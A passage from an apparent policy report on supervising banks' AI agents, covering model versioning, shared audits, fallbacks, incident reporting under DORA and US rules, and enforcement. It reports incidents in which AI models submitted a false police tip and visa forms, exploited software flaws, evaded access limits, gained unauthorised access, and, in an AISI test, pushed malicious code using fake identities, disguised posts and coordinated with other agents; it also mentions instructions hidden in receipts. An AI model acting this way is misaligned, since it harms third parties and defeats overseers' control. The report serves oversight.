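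A fixed version also gives fraudsters six months to perfect a message that works on it. Developers object that each old version occupies computers that could run newer ones, and they may not want to keep supplying a version with a known security flaw. A contract could allow early withdrawal for security reasons, but the bank would still have to be ready to restrict the agent at short notice.

Even if the model itself is "fixed," the developer might alter the filters around it or the software that runs it. The bank can look for such changes by running the same 300 stored disputes through the agent every night. If the agent normally refuses about 60 of them and one night refuses 90, the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. The bank can then show the results to the vendor and the developer and ask what they changed.

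When a version must change, the bank needs notice. Two weeks with both versions available would be more useful than sixty days' notice with no access to the new version until the last day, because the bank could compare the two on the same disputes. The notice should also describe any known changes in behaviour, though this is only part of the evidence a developer should supply.

### Audits that banks share

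A developer with 10,000 business customers cannot let each of them send auditors, and an audit for one customer could expose another's data. DORA lets a bank and the developer agree on other forms of assurance when an audit would affect other customers' rights. Banks could instead share the work of auditing the developer.

Suppose twenty banks use the same model, and each wants answers to 300 questions about it. Separately, they would ask 6,000 questions. If they agreed on 300 common questions and each added 50 about its own use, they would ask 1,300. They would also have more bargaining power together. The 2023 guidance already lets banks use joint due diligence, provided each bank considers what the results mean for its own activity. The agencies' September proposal would explicitly recognise consortia and standard-setting bodies.

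*Banking Innovation Standards Development Organization* (2026), a plan from August, proposes a body that would certify the reusable parts of a supplier review, including reviews of particular models, and leave each bank to make the judgements specific to it. This division is sensible because a shared auditor could test whether a model follows instructions hidden in receipts, but only the bank using the refund agent could test whether the model interprets that bank's dispute rules correctly.

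The main difficulty with certification is speed. If it took three months, the developer would have replaced the refund agent's model twice before the certificate arrived. A shared set of tests that runs on each new version within days would be more useful, even if it covered less. Any mistake in the shared tests would affect all twenty banks, so each bank should also keep some tests of its own.

### A second model in reserve

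A bank that depends on one developer can keep another company's model ready as a fallback, but the substitute will behave differently. If the two models disagreed on 6% of disputes, switching would change the outcome of 1,200 cases a month. The substitute might be better overall and still make mistakes that employees have not learned to expect. The bank's engineers also wrote and adjusted their instructions for the first model, and the substitute may interpret them differently.

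The bank therefore has to validate the fallback and repeat the tests when either model changes. It could also continuously send the fallback 5% of disputes, or 1,000 a month, so that the bank always has recent results. An examiner should check that the fallback doesn't use the first model's cloud host or software vendor, because the same outage could then stop both. Switching also raises a privacy concern, because it sends customers' messages to another company. The OCC's framework, as Morrison Foerster describes it, suggests that a bank may revisit its privacy checks when the model or provider changes.

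For a short outage, a cruder fallback may be better. Suppose half of all disputes are for $50 or less. A simple program with no language model could pay all of those and leave the rest to employees. In a week it would pay about 2,300 disputes for at most $117,000, and employees would decide another 2,300, enough work for about fifteen people. Some of the payments would be undeserved, but the bank would know the maximum cost in advance. The bank should not announce the arrangement, because announcing it would attract false claims.

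### When many banks need the same developer

A fallback that works for one bank may fail if many banks need it at once. Suppose one developer's model serves 60% of banks' agents and another's serves 20%. If the first developer suddenly withdrew its model and all its banks switched to the second, the second would need four times its usual capacity for banks. A single bank has a similar problem if its backup plans all rely on the same employees, but only supervisors can add up the plans of different banks. They could then ask some banks to use a different fallback or rely on staff for longer.

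Supervisors first need to know which bank depends on which developer. EU registers could provide much of this information. US agencies receive notices under the Bank Service Company Act, but a notice may name only the software vendor, and under the September proposal some banks would keep less extensive inventories. An agency could still ask each bank which model underlies each important agent, how the bank accesses that model, and what the fallback is. A bank with a good inventory would need an afternoon to answer.

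Designating the largest developers as critical would let officials question them directly instead of asking hundreds of banks what the developers had told them. A developer might object that it sells a general-purpose model and cannot know how every bank uses it. That is a good reason to limit oversight to what the developer controls, such as changing versions, keeping old ones available and warning customers about faults. It is a weaker argument against oversight as a whole, since cloud companies also sell general-purpose services and the EU has already designated several of them as critical.

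Designation could also worsen the concentration that led to it if banks took it as a sign of approval and moved more work to the designated developers. An examiner at the refund agent's bank should give the developer no credit for being designated, and should still ask to see the bank's own tests and a fallback that staff have used.

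## Reporting incidents to the supervisor

If twenty banks' agents run on the same faulty model, their supervisor should not have to wait for examinations to find out. Banks must report certain failures within hours or days so that officials can respond while the problem is ongoing. Lawmakers wrote these duties mainly for computer crashes and hacking, but an agent can do a lot of harm without either.

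### What DORA requires

DORA defines an "ICT-related incident" (ICT stands for information and communication technology) as an event, or a series of linked events, that the firm did not plan, that compromises the security of its network and information systems, and that harms its data or services.

Firms only have to report "major" incidents. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), a major incident has to affect critical services, which include any financial service that requires authorisation. It must also meet one of two further conditions. Either an intruder has gained malicious, unauthorised access to the firm's systems in a way that may result in data losses, or the incident meets at least two of these six thresholds:

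| Criterion | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | Over 10% of the service's clients, or over 100,000 clients; over 30% of financial counterparts; over 10% of the service's average daily transactions, by number or value; or any client or counterpart of special importance |
| Reputation | Media coverage, repeated complaints from different clients, a likely failure to meet regulatory requirements, or a likely and material loss of clients |
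| Duration | Over 24 hours, or over 2 hours of downtime in technology that supports a critical or important function |
| Geography | An effect in at least two EU member states |
| Data | Harm to data that affects the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements |
| Cost | Over €100,000 in costs and losses, before any recoveries |

Several small incidents count as one major incident if they have the same apparent root cause, happen at least twice in six months and together meet the test. Banks must check for such patterns every month. This rule suits agents because one badly written instruction can make an agent repeat the same small mistake.

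The bank then sends its supervisor three reports. Their deadlines and contents are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025).

1. The initial notification is due within four hours after the bank classifies the incident as major, and within 24 hours after the bank becomes aware of it. It describes the incident, how the bank discovered it and which criteria it met.
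2. The intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the initial notification, even if nothing has changed. It adds when the incident began, which business processes it affected, what techniques any attacker used and what temporary measures the bank has taken. The bank must update it when normal activity resumes.
3. The final report is due within a month of the latest intermediate report. It gives the root causes, the solution, the costs and any money the bank recovered.

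If a bank takes more than 24 hours to decide that an incident is major, it has four hours from that decision to report it. When a deadline falls on a weekend, some firms may wait until noon on the next working day, but banks may do this only for the final report. Both regulations were still in force with these figures in the first half of 2026.

### The US 36-hour rule

The three US banking agencies have had a simpler rule since 2022. A bank must notify its main federal supervisor as soon as possible, and no later than 36 hours after it determines that it has had a "notification incident". This is an incident that causes actual harm to a computer system or its data and has materially disrupted, or is reasonably likely to materially disrupt, the bank's services to a material portion of its customers, a business line whose failure would cost it material revenue or value, or operations that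 matter to US financial stability.

The agencies set no percentages. They also prescribe no form, so a bank can give notice by email or telephone. A company that provides certain services to banks must also tell its bank customers as soon as possible about an incident that has disrupted, or is likely to disrupt, those services for four hours or more.

The American 36-hour deadline runs from when the bank reaches its conclusion, while DORA's 24-hour deadline runs from when the bank learns of the incident. The American rule also requires no second or third report. It takes little effort to follow and warns supervisors early of serious trouble, but they cannot learn what usually goes wrong from a set of phone calls.

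### What firms reported in DORA's first year

The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) covers 3,383 major incidents, or 0.18 per firm subject to DORA. More than 60% came from banks. Banks had been reporting payment incidents since 2018, and small banks in the same group often share systems, so one failure can produce dozens of reports.

Firms classified 51% of the incidents as system failures and only 10% as cybersecurity incidents. Failures at other companies caused 29% of the incidents. Nearly 60% affected fewer than 1,000 clients or none at all. The authorities suggest that firms usually noticed problems early and contained them.

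The incident figures come from the firms, and some are poor. The authorities left out about 15% of the incidents that firms notified because no final report arrived in time. Firms reported costs of zero or less than €1,000 for about half of the incidents. The authorities suspect this is partly a mistake, because staff time spent on an incident counts as a cost. Some firms entered a date where the form asked how much money they had recovered. The authorities expect automatic checks in a new reporting system to help.

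The figures also do not show how many incidents involved AI agents. Firms choose from five broad causes: malicious actions, process failure, system failure, human error and external events. If a bank's agent misreads a customer's email, the bank could reasonably choose process failure, system failure or, if an employee wrote the agent's instructions badly, human error.

### A weekend of wrong refunds

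Suppose the bank in the invented refund example is in the EU. A music festival postpones its concerts, and the bank lifts the agent's daily cap of $150,000 because it expects a rush of claims. The bank's dispute rules allow refunds for cancelled events but not for postponed ones. The agent treats the two the same. Between 9 a.m. on Saturday and 3 p.m. on Sunday, it wrongly pays 1,500 customers $300 each, or $450,000 in total.

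Disputes arrive at three times the usual rate, so the agent handles about 2,500 in those 30 hours. An alert about the refund rate goes out at midnight on Saturday, but the employee on duty does not read it until 3 p.m. on Sunday, when she stops the agent.

| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| Critical services | Met, because payment services require authorisation |
| Clients | 7.5% of the people who dispute a payment in a normal month, but about 60% of those who did so in the 30 hours |
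| Transactions | Met if the bank compares the 1,500 payments with its 467 or so normal daily refunds; not met if it compares them with a million daily card payments |
| Reputation | Probably not met at first, because few people complain about receiving money |
| Duration | Met, at 30 hours |
| Geography | Met if the payments affected customers in two or more member states |
| Data | Doubtful, because the records correctly show what the agent paid |
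| Cost | Met, even if the bank later recovers the money |

Duration and cost are enough to make this a major incident. If the tickets had cost $60 each, the loss would have been $90,000, below the cost threshold. The bank's duty to report might then depend on whether it regarded refunds as a separate service or as part of its card business. An examiner should ask the bank to make that choice in writing before an incident occurs.

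Wrongful refusals are harder to catch. If the agent had refused 1,500 valid claims of $300, the bank would at first have been $450,000 better off. The cost criterion includes compensation to customers, but the bank will not estimate compensation until it knows the refusals were wrong. Repeated complaints would meet the reputation criterion and, together with the duration, make the incident major. If most of the customers gave up, the bank might never report the incident.

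The bank classifies the incident as major at 8 p.m. on Sunday, so it must send the initial notification by midnight. The supervisor might also ask when the bank became aware of the problem. If the bank became aware when the alert went out, the 24-hour limit also ends at midnight on Sunday. If it became aware when the employee read the alert, the limit ends at 3 p.m. on Monday. The first interpretation is better because the second gives a bank more time if nobody reads its alerts.

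The intermediate report is due by midnight on Wednesday, and the final report a month later. On Sunday evening the bank should also ask the developer to keep the faulty version available so the bank can rerun cases for these reports.

The bank would probably not have to report anything under the US rule, because it kept serving its customers throughout and $450,000 is not a material loss for a large bank.

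### Whether a bad judgement is an incident

Another problem with applying DORA to the festival refunds is that an ICT-related incident has to compromise the security of the bank's systems, and all of them worked. The model answered, the payment system enforced the $500 limit, and the logs recorded every refund. If an employee had confused postponed concerts with cancelled ones, nobody would have called it a technology incident.

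But if a conventional program had paid the same claims because of a programming error, most people would call it a system failure. EU authorities already count system failures that involve no attacker, and they included the April 2025 power cut in Spain and Portugal in their account of the year. It would be odd to exempt the bank from reporting because its software made the mistake by misreading a word.

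For payments, this question is largely irrelevant under DORA, because banks must also report major "operational or security payment-related incidents", whether or not they are related to technology. The bank therefore has to report the festival refunds if they meet the thresholds, even if the agent's mistake did not compromise the security of the bank's systems.

If an agent wrongly rejected 1,500 mortgage applications, the payments provision would not apply, so the bank could argue that these were bad decisions but not an incident. Supervisors could settle this by stating that an agent's repeated failure to follow the bank's own rules counts as an incident, whatever the cause.

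### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). A November report in Futurism on Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that the tool, Binance's own, was the only new element.

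DORA covers crypto-asset firms as well as banks. If it had applied to the whole exchange, the theft would clearly have been a major incident. The loss was tens of thousands of times the €100,000 threshold, and malicious access that may lead to data losses is enough even if no other threshold is met. If Binance had noticed the hijacking of the tool, it might therefore have had to report it before any money left. It would not have had to report the sham interviews, though a firm may voluntarily warn its supervisor about a significant cyber threat.

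The same rule could treat a small fraud against the refund agent as more serious than a much larger loss from honest mistakes. Suppose a customer hides an instruction in a receipt and gets an undeserved $500. The agent used its own login on the customer's behalf, which is much like giving the customer access to the bank's systems, though a lawyer could argue that the customer only sent a message. If the agent could also have revealed other customers' records, this fraud might be a major incident, while 1,500 honest mistakes costing $60 each might not be. Supervisors would need to know about both, but the $500 fraud hardly needs a report within 24 hours unless the wording works on other agents.

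### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reported that the model's task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, but it left the name and contact fields blank.

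Anthropic's Claude submitted a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police's unsolved murder website. Anthropic notified the police on October 7, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police had marked the tip as spam. The Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

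If a bank's agent had done this, DORA would probably not have required a report. The episode met two thresholds because it lasted more than 24 hours and newspapers covered it. But it affected none of the sender's critical services, and nobody broke into anything. The thresholds measure harm to a financial firm and its clients, while the harm here was to a police department and potentially to a grieving family.

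DORA's deadlines would not have shortened most of the delay either. By the White House's account, Anthropic discovered this group of incidents in late September. With a 24-hour deadline, the police would have learned of the model's action a week or more sooner, but it had already gone unnoticed for about ten weeks. The police could not have reported it themselves, because they had no way to know that an AI model had written the tip.

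The tip was one of several cases. In Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, the company described four kinds of behaviour by Claude models:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a token or a fee that restricted access to data;
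- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. One testing model had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public form, one in May and 19 in August, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The department processed none of them. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal and said it had notified each agency. It did not name the organisations because, it said, they had asked not to be named and naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems. A developer could give a supervisor those names in an incident report without making them public.

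### What Anthropic's searches missed

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for a more serious kind of incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access.

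The search missed some records, which Anthropic's staff found in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator. These records contained a fourth case, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those and found no other case of similar or worse severity.

The first search missed a case because it covered the wrong records, so a bank that finds one incident should check that its list of records is complete before it reports that there were no others. The bank also has to search for the right kind of event. The false tip was less severe than a break-in and looked like ordinary use of a website, so a search for break-ins could easily miss it. Similarly, a payment in the refund agent's traces may look normal even if it breaks the bank's dispute rules.

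Anthropic has since tried to shorten the time between an action and its discovery. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

### The AI Security Institute's July incident

AISI, the British research body, found a serious incident of its own much faster. It was testing how well seven AI models could solve a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. On the morning of July 28, 2026, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* explains what staff found in the records.

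An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. One agent left public notes offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

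AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. It then reviewed all 122 runs and counted 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took the other 17, in nine of its 43 runs. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It notified the software platform GitHub and other affected parties, and published its account on August 4, a week after the alert.

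AISI took longer to detect the incident than to contain it. The agents' behaviour had begun on July 25, three days before the alert. The alert came from general network monitoring rather than from monitoring of the agents' actions. If the agent had not used Tor, AISI might have taken much longer to notice.

The report is useful partly because AISI described its own mistakes. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters. In some runs, faulty instructions had led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond its intended scope. AISI had also never told the agents what they must not do online. Someone who knew only which model was involved would have missed most of this, so a bank's report on an agent should also describe the bank's own instructions and settings.

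According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators asked whether publicly disclosed incidents of this kind were a stunt to show off powerful new models. A confidential report to a supervisor would avoid that suspicion.

Investigating the cause took far longer. AISI (2026) published a follow-up on October 23, 87 days after the alert. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in the accompanying study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, and found that Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

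A bank subject to DORA's deadlines could not wait three months to send its first full account. It could get more time for the final report by updating its intermediate report, but it may still not have a complete explanation by then. In that case, it should say that it does not know why the agent acted as it did, and list what it has changed to limit the damage if the agent does it again. If the supervisor insists on a single root cause, the bank will probably supply a neat explanation whether or not it is true.

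### What AI developers have to report

Developers have their own reporting duties, though lawmakers aimed most of these at much larger disasters than a weekend of bad refunds.

| Rule | Who must report | Main triggers | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took over 10²⁵ operations | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | Duty since August 2025, with enforcement powers from August 2026 |
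| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches of the model | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Voluntary, but signatories can use it to show compliance with the Act |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with a model, catastrophic harm, and certain deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
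| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models; the main duties start at $500 million in annual revenue | Similar to California's | 72 hours | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| White House statement | All AI companies | "Incidents involving their models" | Immediately | Announced on October 9, 2026, with no stated penalty |

Signatories to the EU code have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. They then update the report at least every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

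The EU AI Act also requires suppliers of "high-risk" systems to report incidents, generally within 15 days. But the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but not card disputes, so the refund agent would probably fall outside this rule anyway.

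In California, harm counts as catastrophic if one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. If the refund agent's developer supplied the same faulty model to twenty banks and each wrongly paid out $450,000, the total would be $9 million, less than 1% of the $1 billion threshold. The state laws may also not last in their present form, because President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

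None of the four written sets of rules clearly covers the false tip to the Philadelphia police. The White House's demand does, since it applies to any incident, but it does not define an incident, so a developer could not tell whether to report every wrong refund or only some. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described the demand as the first "action" of the administration's Super Intelligence Force, prompted by the visa applications. The task force told companies that notification was "not optional", but Curi and colleagues point out that its statement left enforcement and penalties unclear.

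New York's arrangement may prove the most useful for banks. The office that will receive developers' reports is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. If a developer and several banks reported the same faulty model, one department could combine their reports.

### Near misses

A near miss is an error that a control, a person or luck stops before it does harm. The maintainer who rejected the malicious code turned a serious attack into a near miss. AISI wrote that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". DORA and the 36-hour rule do not require firms to report near misses.

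As an alternative, American pilots and other aviation workers have been able to send confidential reports of errors and close calls to NASA since 1976. NASA removes the names and shares what it learns. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days. The arrangement works partly because NASA does not punish anyone.

Bank supervisors could start more simply, by having each bank report every month how many times a control stopped its agent from exceeding its permissions, along with the model version. Suppose twenty banks normally average one such attempt a month each, and after a model change each bank has four. A single bank would see four or more by chance about one month in fifty, and might reasonably ignore it. But a rise from twenty attempts to eighty across all the banks would almost certainly have a common cause,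 and the supervisor could warn them all before any attempt succeeded.

This reporting would fail if supervisors held a high count against a bank, because banks would find reasons to count fewer incidents. The European Supervisory Authorities already warn that the number of incidents does not by itself indicate risk. A bank that reports no blocked attempts in a year may have an excellent agent, or its monitoring may not be working.

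### Split knowledge and duplicate reports

After the festival weekend, the bank knows which customers the agent paid but may not know that the developer changed how the model handles notices about events. The developer knows about the change and may have heard similar complaints from other customers, but it doesn't know how much money left the bank. If each reports only what it knows, and to a different authority, nobody has the full explanation.

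The American rule on service providers covers only disruptions, so it does not help when a model keeps running but gives bad answers. The bank's contract should therefore require the developer to tell customers about known faults in a model's behaviour as well as outages, and to help with the final report.

A single problem can also produce too many reports. If it affected twenty EU banks, they would send at least 60 reports under DORA. A leak of personal data would require separate reports to data protection authorities, normally within 72 hours, and the developer might also have to notify the EU's AI Office. DORA already allows a supplier, under certain conditions, to send one combined report on behalf of all the firms its failure affected. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single entry point for reports under several EU laws, including DORA.

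Combining the reports should preserve the differences between banks. The same model might wrongly pay $450,000 at a bank that had lifted its cap but only $50,000 at one that had not. A shared reference number for the underlying fault would let officials connect the reports while each bank still described its own part.

### What an agent incident form would need

Most of DORA's questions still make sense for an agent, but a bank could answer all of them without naming the model version or attaching the agent's instructions. The table lists questions a supplementary page might include, with the answers the refund agent's bank could give after the festival weekend.

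| Question | The bank's answer |
|---|---|
| Which agent, model version and instructions were in use, and which companies supplied them? | Refund agent; version and instructions attached; software vendor, cloud host and developer named |
| What could the agent do, and what did it do wrong? | It could refund up to $500, and it paid for postponed events as if they were cancelled |
| How many cases were wrong, including refusals? | 1,500 wrong refunds; employees are still checking the other 1,000 or so decisions |
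| When did the first error, the first alert and the shutdown occur? | Saturday 9 a.m.; Saturday midnight; Sunday 3 p.m. |
| Which controls worked, failed or were off? | The $500 limit worked; nobody read the alert for 15 hours; a manager had lifted the daily cap |
| Did anyone try to manipulate the agent? | No sign of it in the 200 messages read so far |
| Does the error happen again? | In 18 of 20 reruns on the same version, and 17 of 20 on the next one |
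| What evidence has the bank kept? | All traces, and the developer's written promise to keep the version available for three months |
| Who else knows? | The vendor and developer, under a shared reference number |

The bank could not complete all of this by midnight on Sunday, so it should send the version, permissions and times with the initial notification, because they are easy to find and may help other banks immediately. The rerun results can follow in the intermediate report. If the next version makes the same mistake in 17 of 20 reruns, the supervisor learns that waiting for the developer's next update would not have solved the problem, and that other banks may have it too.

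The form should also have a box for "we do not know yet", with a space for the date by which the bank expects an answer. Otherwise a tired employee will be tempted to guess, and the guess may still be in the official statistics a year later.

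## Findings, ratings and enforcement

A supervisor learns what is wrong at a bank from an examination or an incident report, and then has to get the bank to fix it. Supervisors can start with a remark that the bank may ignore and go as far as ending its deposit insurance.

### From a remark to a public order

| Measure | What it means for the bank | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory observation | An examiner points out a weakness, and the bank may do nothing | No |
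| Matter requiring attention (MRA) | The board must hear of the weakness, and the bank must correct it | No |
| Lower rating | The bank may pay more for deposit insurance and find it harder to expand | No |
| Memorandum of understanding | The bank signs a plan of repairs with its supervisor | Usually not |
| Cease-and-desist order | The bank must stop a practice or repair its effects, and a court can enforce this | Yes |
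| Civil money penalty | The bank pays a fine, sometimes for each day the practice continues | Yes |
| End of deposit insurance | The bank can no longer take insured deposits | Yes |

The Federal Reserve also issues a more urgent kind of MRA, the matter requiring immediate attention. Orders can also limit a bank's business. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, after employees opened accounts without customers' permission. It lifted the limit in June 2025.

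Supervisors give each bank a CAMELS rating, which covers capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (whether the bank can pay out cash on demand) and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners grade each component from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), then assign a composite grade that is not a simple average. More than 8,500 US institutions have these confidential ratings, according to Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026). Research that the agencies cite in the Federal Register (2026) suggests that the ratings predict bank failures better than balance sheets alone, and that banks lend less after a downgrade.

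### Whether supervision works

Supervisors spend more time on banks in trouble, so simply comparing banks that get more attention with those that get less would make supervision look harmful. Economists have therefore looked for banks that got more or less attention for reasons unrelated to their condition.

Supervisors give extra attention to the largest banks in each of the Federal Reserve's twelve districts, but a bank that ranks among the top five in one district might rank much lower in another. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares top-five banks with banks of similar size in other districts. The more closely supervised banks had safer loans and steadier earnings, without growing more slowly or earning less.

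Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) studied the effects of a 1983 decision by the federal regulator of savings and loans (mostly mortgage lenders) to move a district office from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of the supervisory staff stayed behind, so institutions in five states had fewer examinations for some time. These institutions grew faster and took more risk than similar ones elsewhere, and their failures were more expensive. The move was unrelated to the institutions' condition, so this is good evidence that examinations restrain risk.

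Chance partly determined which small banks Italy's central bank inspected, and Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues (2021) used this to study the effects of inspection. Inspected banks then classified more of their loans as bad, which suggests they had been hiding losses. They cut lending for a while, mainly to weak firms, and lent more to productive ones. The refund agent's bank might likewise report more wrong refusals after an examination, and an examiner should probably welcome this.

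Examiners also differ in how strictly they rate the same bank. State and federal examiners take turns examining many state-chartered banks, on a schedule fixed in advance. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues found that federal examiners downgraded these banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. Bank failures were more common where state supervision was more lenient. These examiners were trained, used a common scale and drew on decades of practice, so examiners of AI agents will probably disagree even more.

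These studies measure the average effect of supervision, mostly on lending. Silicon Valley Bank shows how it can fail in a single case.

### Silicon Valley Bank

When the bank failed on March 10, 2023, it had 31 open findings, not counting four on consumer compliance, according to a list the Federal Reserve published. Twelve were classed as urgent, and the oldest dated from June 2019. At least 13 concerned computer systems and data. Only one was directly about interest rate risk, although rising rates had caused large losses on the bank's securities.

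Six others, on liquidity, were very much to the point. In November 2021, examiners criticised the bank's assumptions about how quickly depositors would leave and its failure to test its sources of emergency cash. Escalation then went as follows:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2, 2021 | Examiners issue the six liquidity findings. They consider a lower governance rating but decide they need more evidence. |
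| May 31, 2022 | They issue three urgent findings, on the board, risk management and internal audit. |
| August 17, 2022 | They lower the management and composite ratings from 2 to 3, and plan a memorandum of understanding. |
| November 15, 2022 | They issue the finding on interest rate models. A further downgrade is planned but never issued. |
| March 9, 2023 | Depositors withdraw more than $40 billion. Managers expect to lose $100 billion more the next day. |
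| March 10, 2023 | California's regulator closes the bank. The memorandum is still a draft. |

Sixteen months passed between the liquidity findings and the bank's failure, long enough for the refund agent's model to change eleven times. Supervisors were reluctant to overturn a satisfactory rating their colleagues had given only months earlier, and the bank's profits reassured them. Several offices had to agree on the memorandum, and some staff wanted to wait for the next examinations in case the results changed what it should say.

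Meanwhile the bank addressed its problems mainly by changing the assumptions in its models. In October 2022, when its own stress tests showed that it lacked enough cash, it changed the tests' assumptions, which cut the amount it appeared to need by about $13 billion. In April it had assumed that deposits would stay longer, which reduced the interest rate risk its model showed. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* points out that the bank had taken no risk off its balance sheet.

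The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* set out four conclusions from its 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank. The bank's directors and managers failed to manage its risks. Supervisors did not appreciate how vulnerable it was. When they did find weaknesses, they did not do enough to make the bank fix them quickly. Looser rules after 2018 and pressure to be less assertive weakened supervision.

The last conclusion is in dispute. Davis Polk, a law firm, notes that the Federal Reserve's inspector general was more critical of the supervisory staff and did not blame a less assertive culture. In 2026 the Federal Reserve's Michelle Bowman announced initial findings from a new review by an outside firm, Starling. Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says* reports that Starling blamed diffuse decision-making and a "culture of risk aversion" among supervisors, and rejected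 deregulation as a cause. A June 2026 letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website questioned Starling's independence because of the firm's ties to Randal Quarles, who led the Federal Reserve's supervision when it loosened the rules.

Whoever is right about the cause, supervisors had known about serious faults for more than a year without getting them fixed. When examiners write a finding about an agent, they should therefore also plan the repair and any limits that apply until it is done.

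### The higher thresholds of 2026

The OCC and the FDIC have since narrowed what examiners may formally criticise. Their joint rule took effect on November 2, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). An examiner may now issue an MRA in only two situations:

- The bank has departed from generally accepted standards of prudent operation, and this has materially harmed its financial condition or could reasonably be expected to do so under foreseeable conditions. A material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund also counts.
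- The bank has actually broken a banking or banking-related law.

A rule from the OCC and FDIC now sets a stricter test for an "unsafe or unsound practice", which can justify a cease-and-desist order. Harm that has not happened yet must be "likely". The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

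Weaknesses that fall short of these tests can become supervisory observations. Examiners are not allowed to demand a plan to deal with an observation or to track whether the bank acts on it. They also cannot turn it into an MRA just because the bank has ignored it at several examinations, as the OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) explains.

Suppose the refund agent's bank has $5 billion of capital. The most the agent can normally pay out in a month, $10 million, is 0.2% of that. If the bank accepts new versions of the model without testing them, the examiner would probably have to call this an observation, and could repeat it every year without effect. But the agencies accept that a computer weakness attackers commonly exploit could be serious enough to be more than an observation, so an agent whose login opens every customer's account might qualify.

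Wrong refusals might violate the law, since US law gives customers rights when they dispute a card payment. The agencies intend to issue MRAs only for "substantive" violations, which include repeated ones and those with more than a minimal effect on customers. Hundreds of unlawful refusals could meet this test. But the two agencies will not issue MRAs for violations of federal consumer financial law at banks with more than $10 billion in assets, because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau supervises those banks' compliance with that law.

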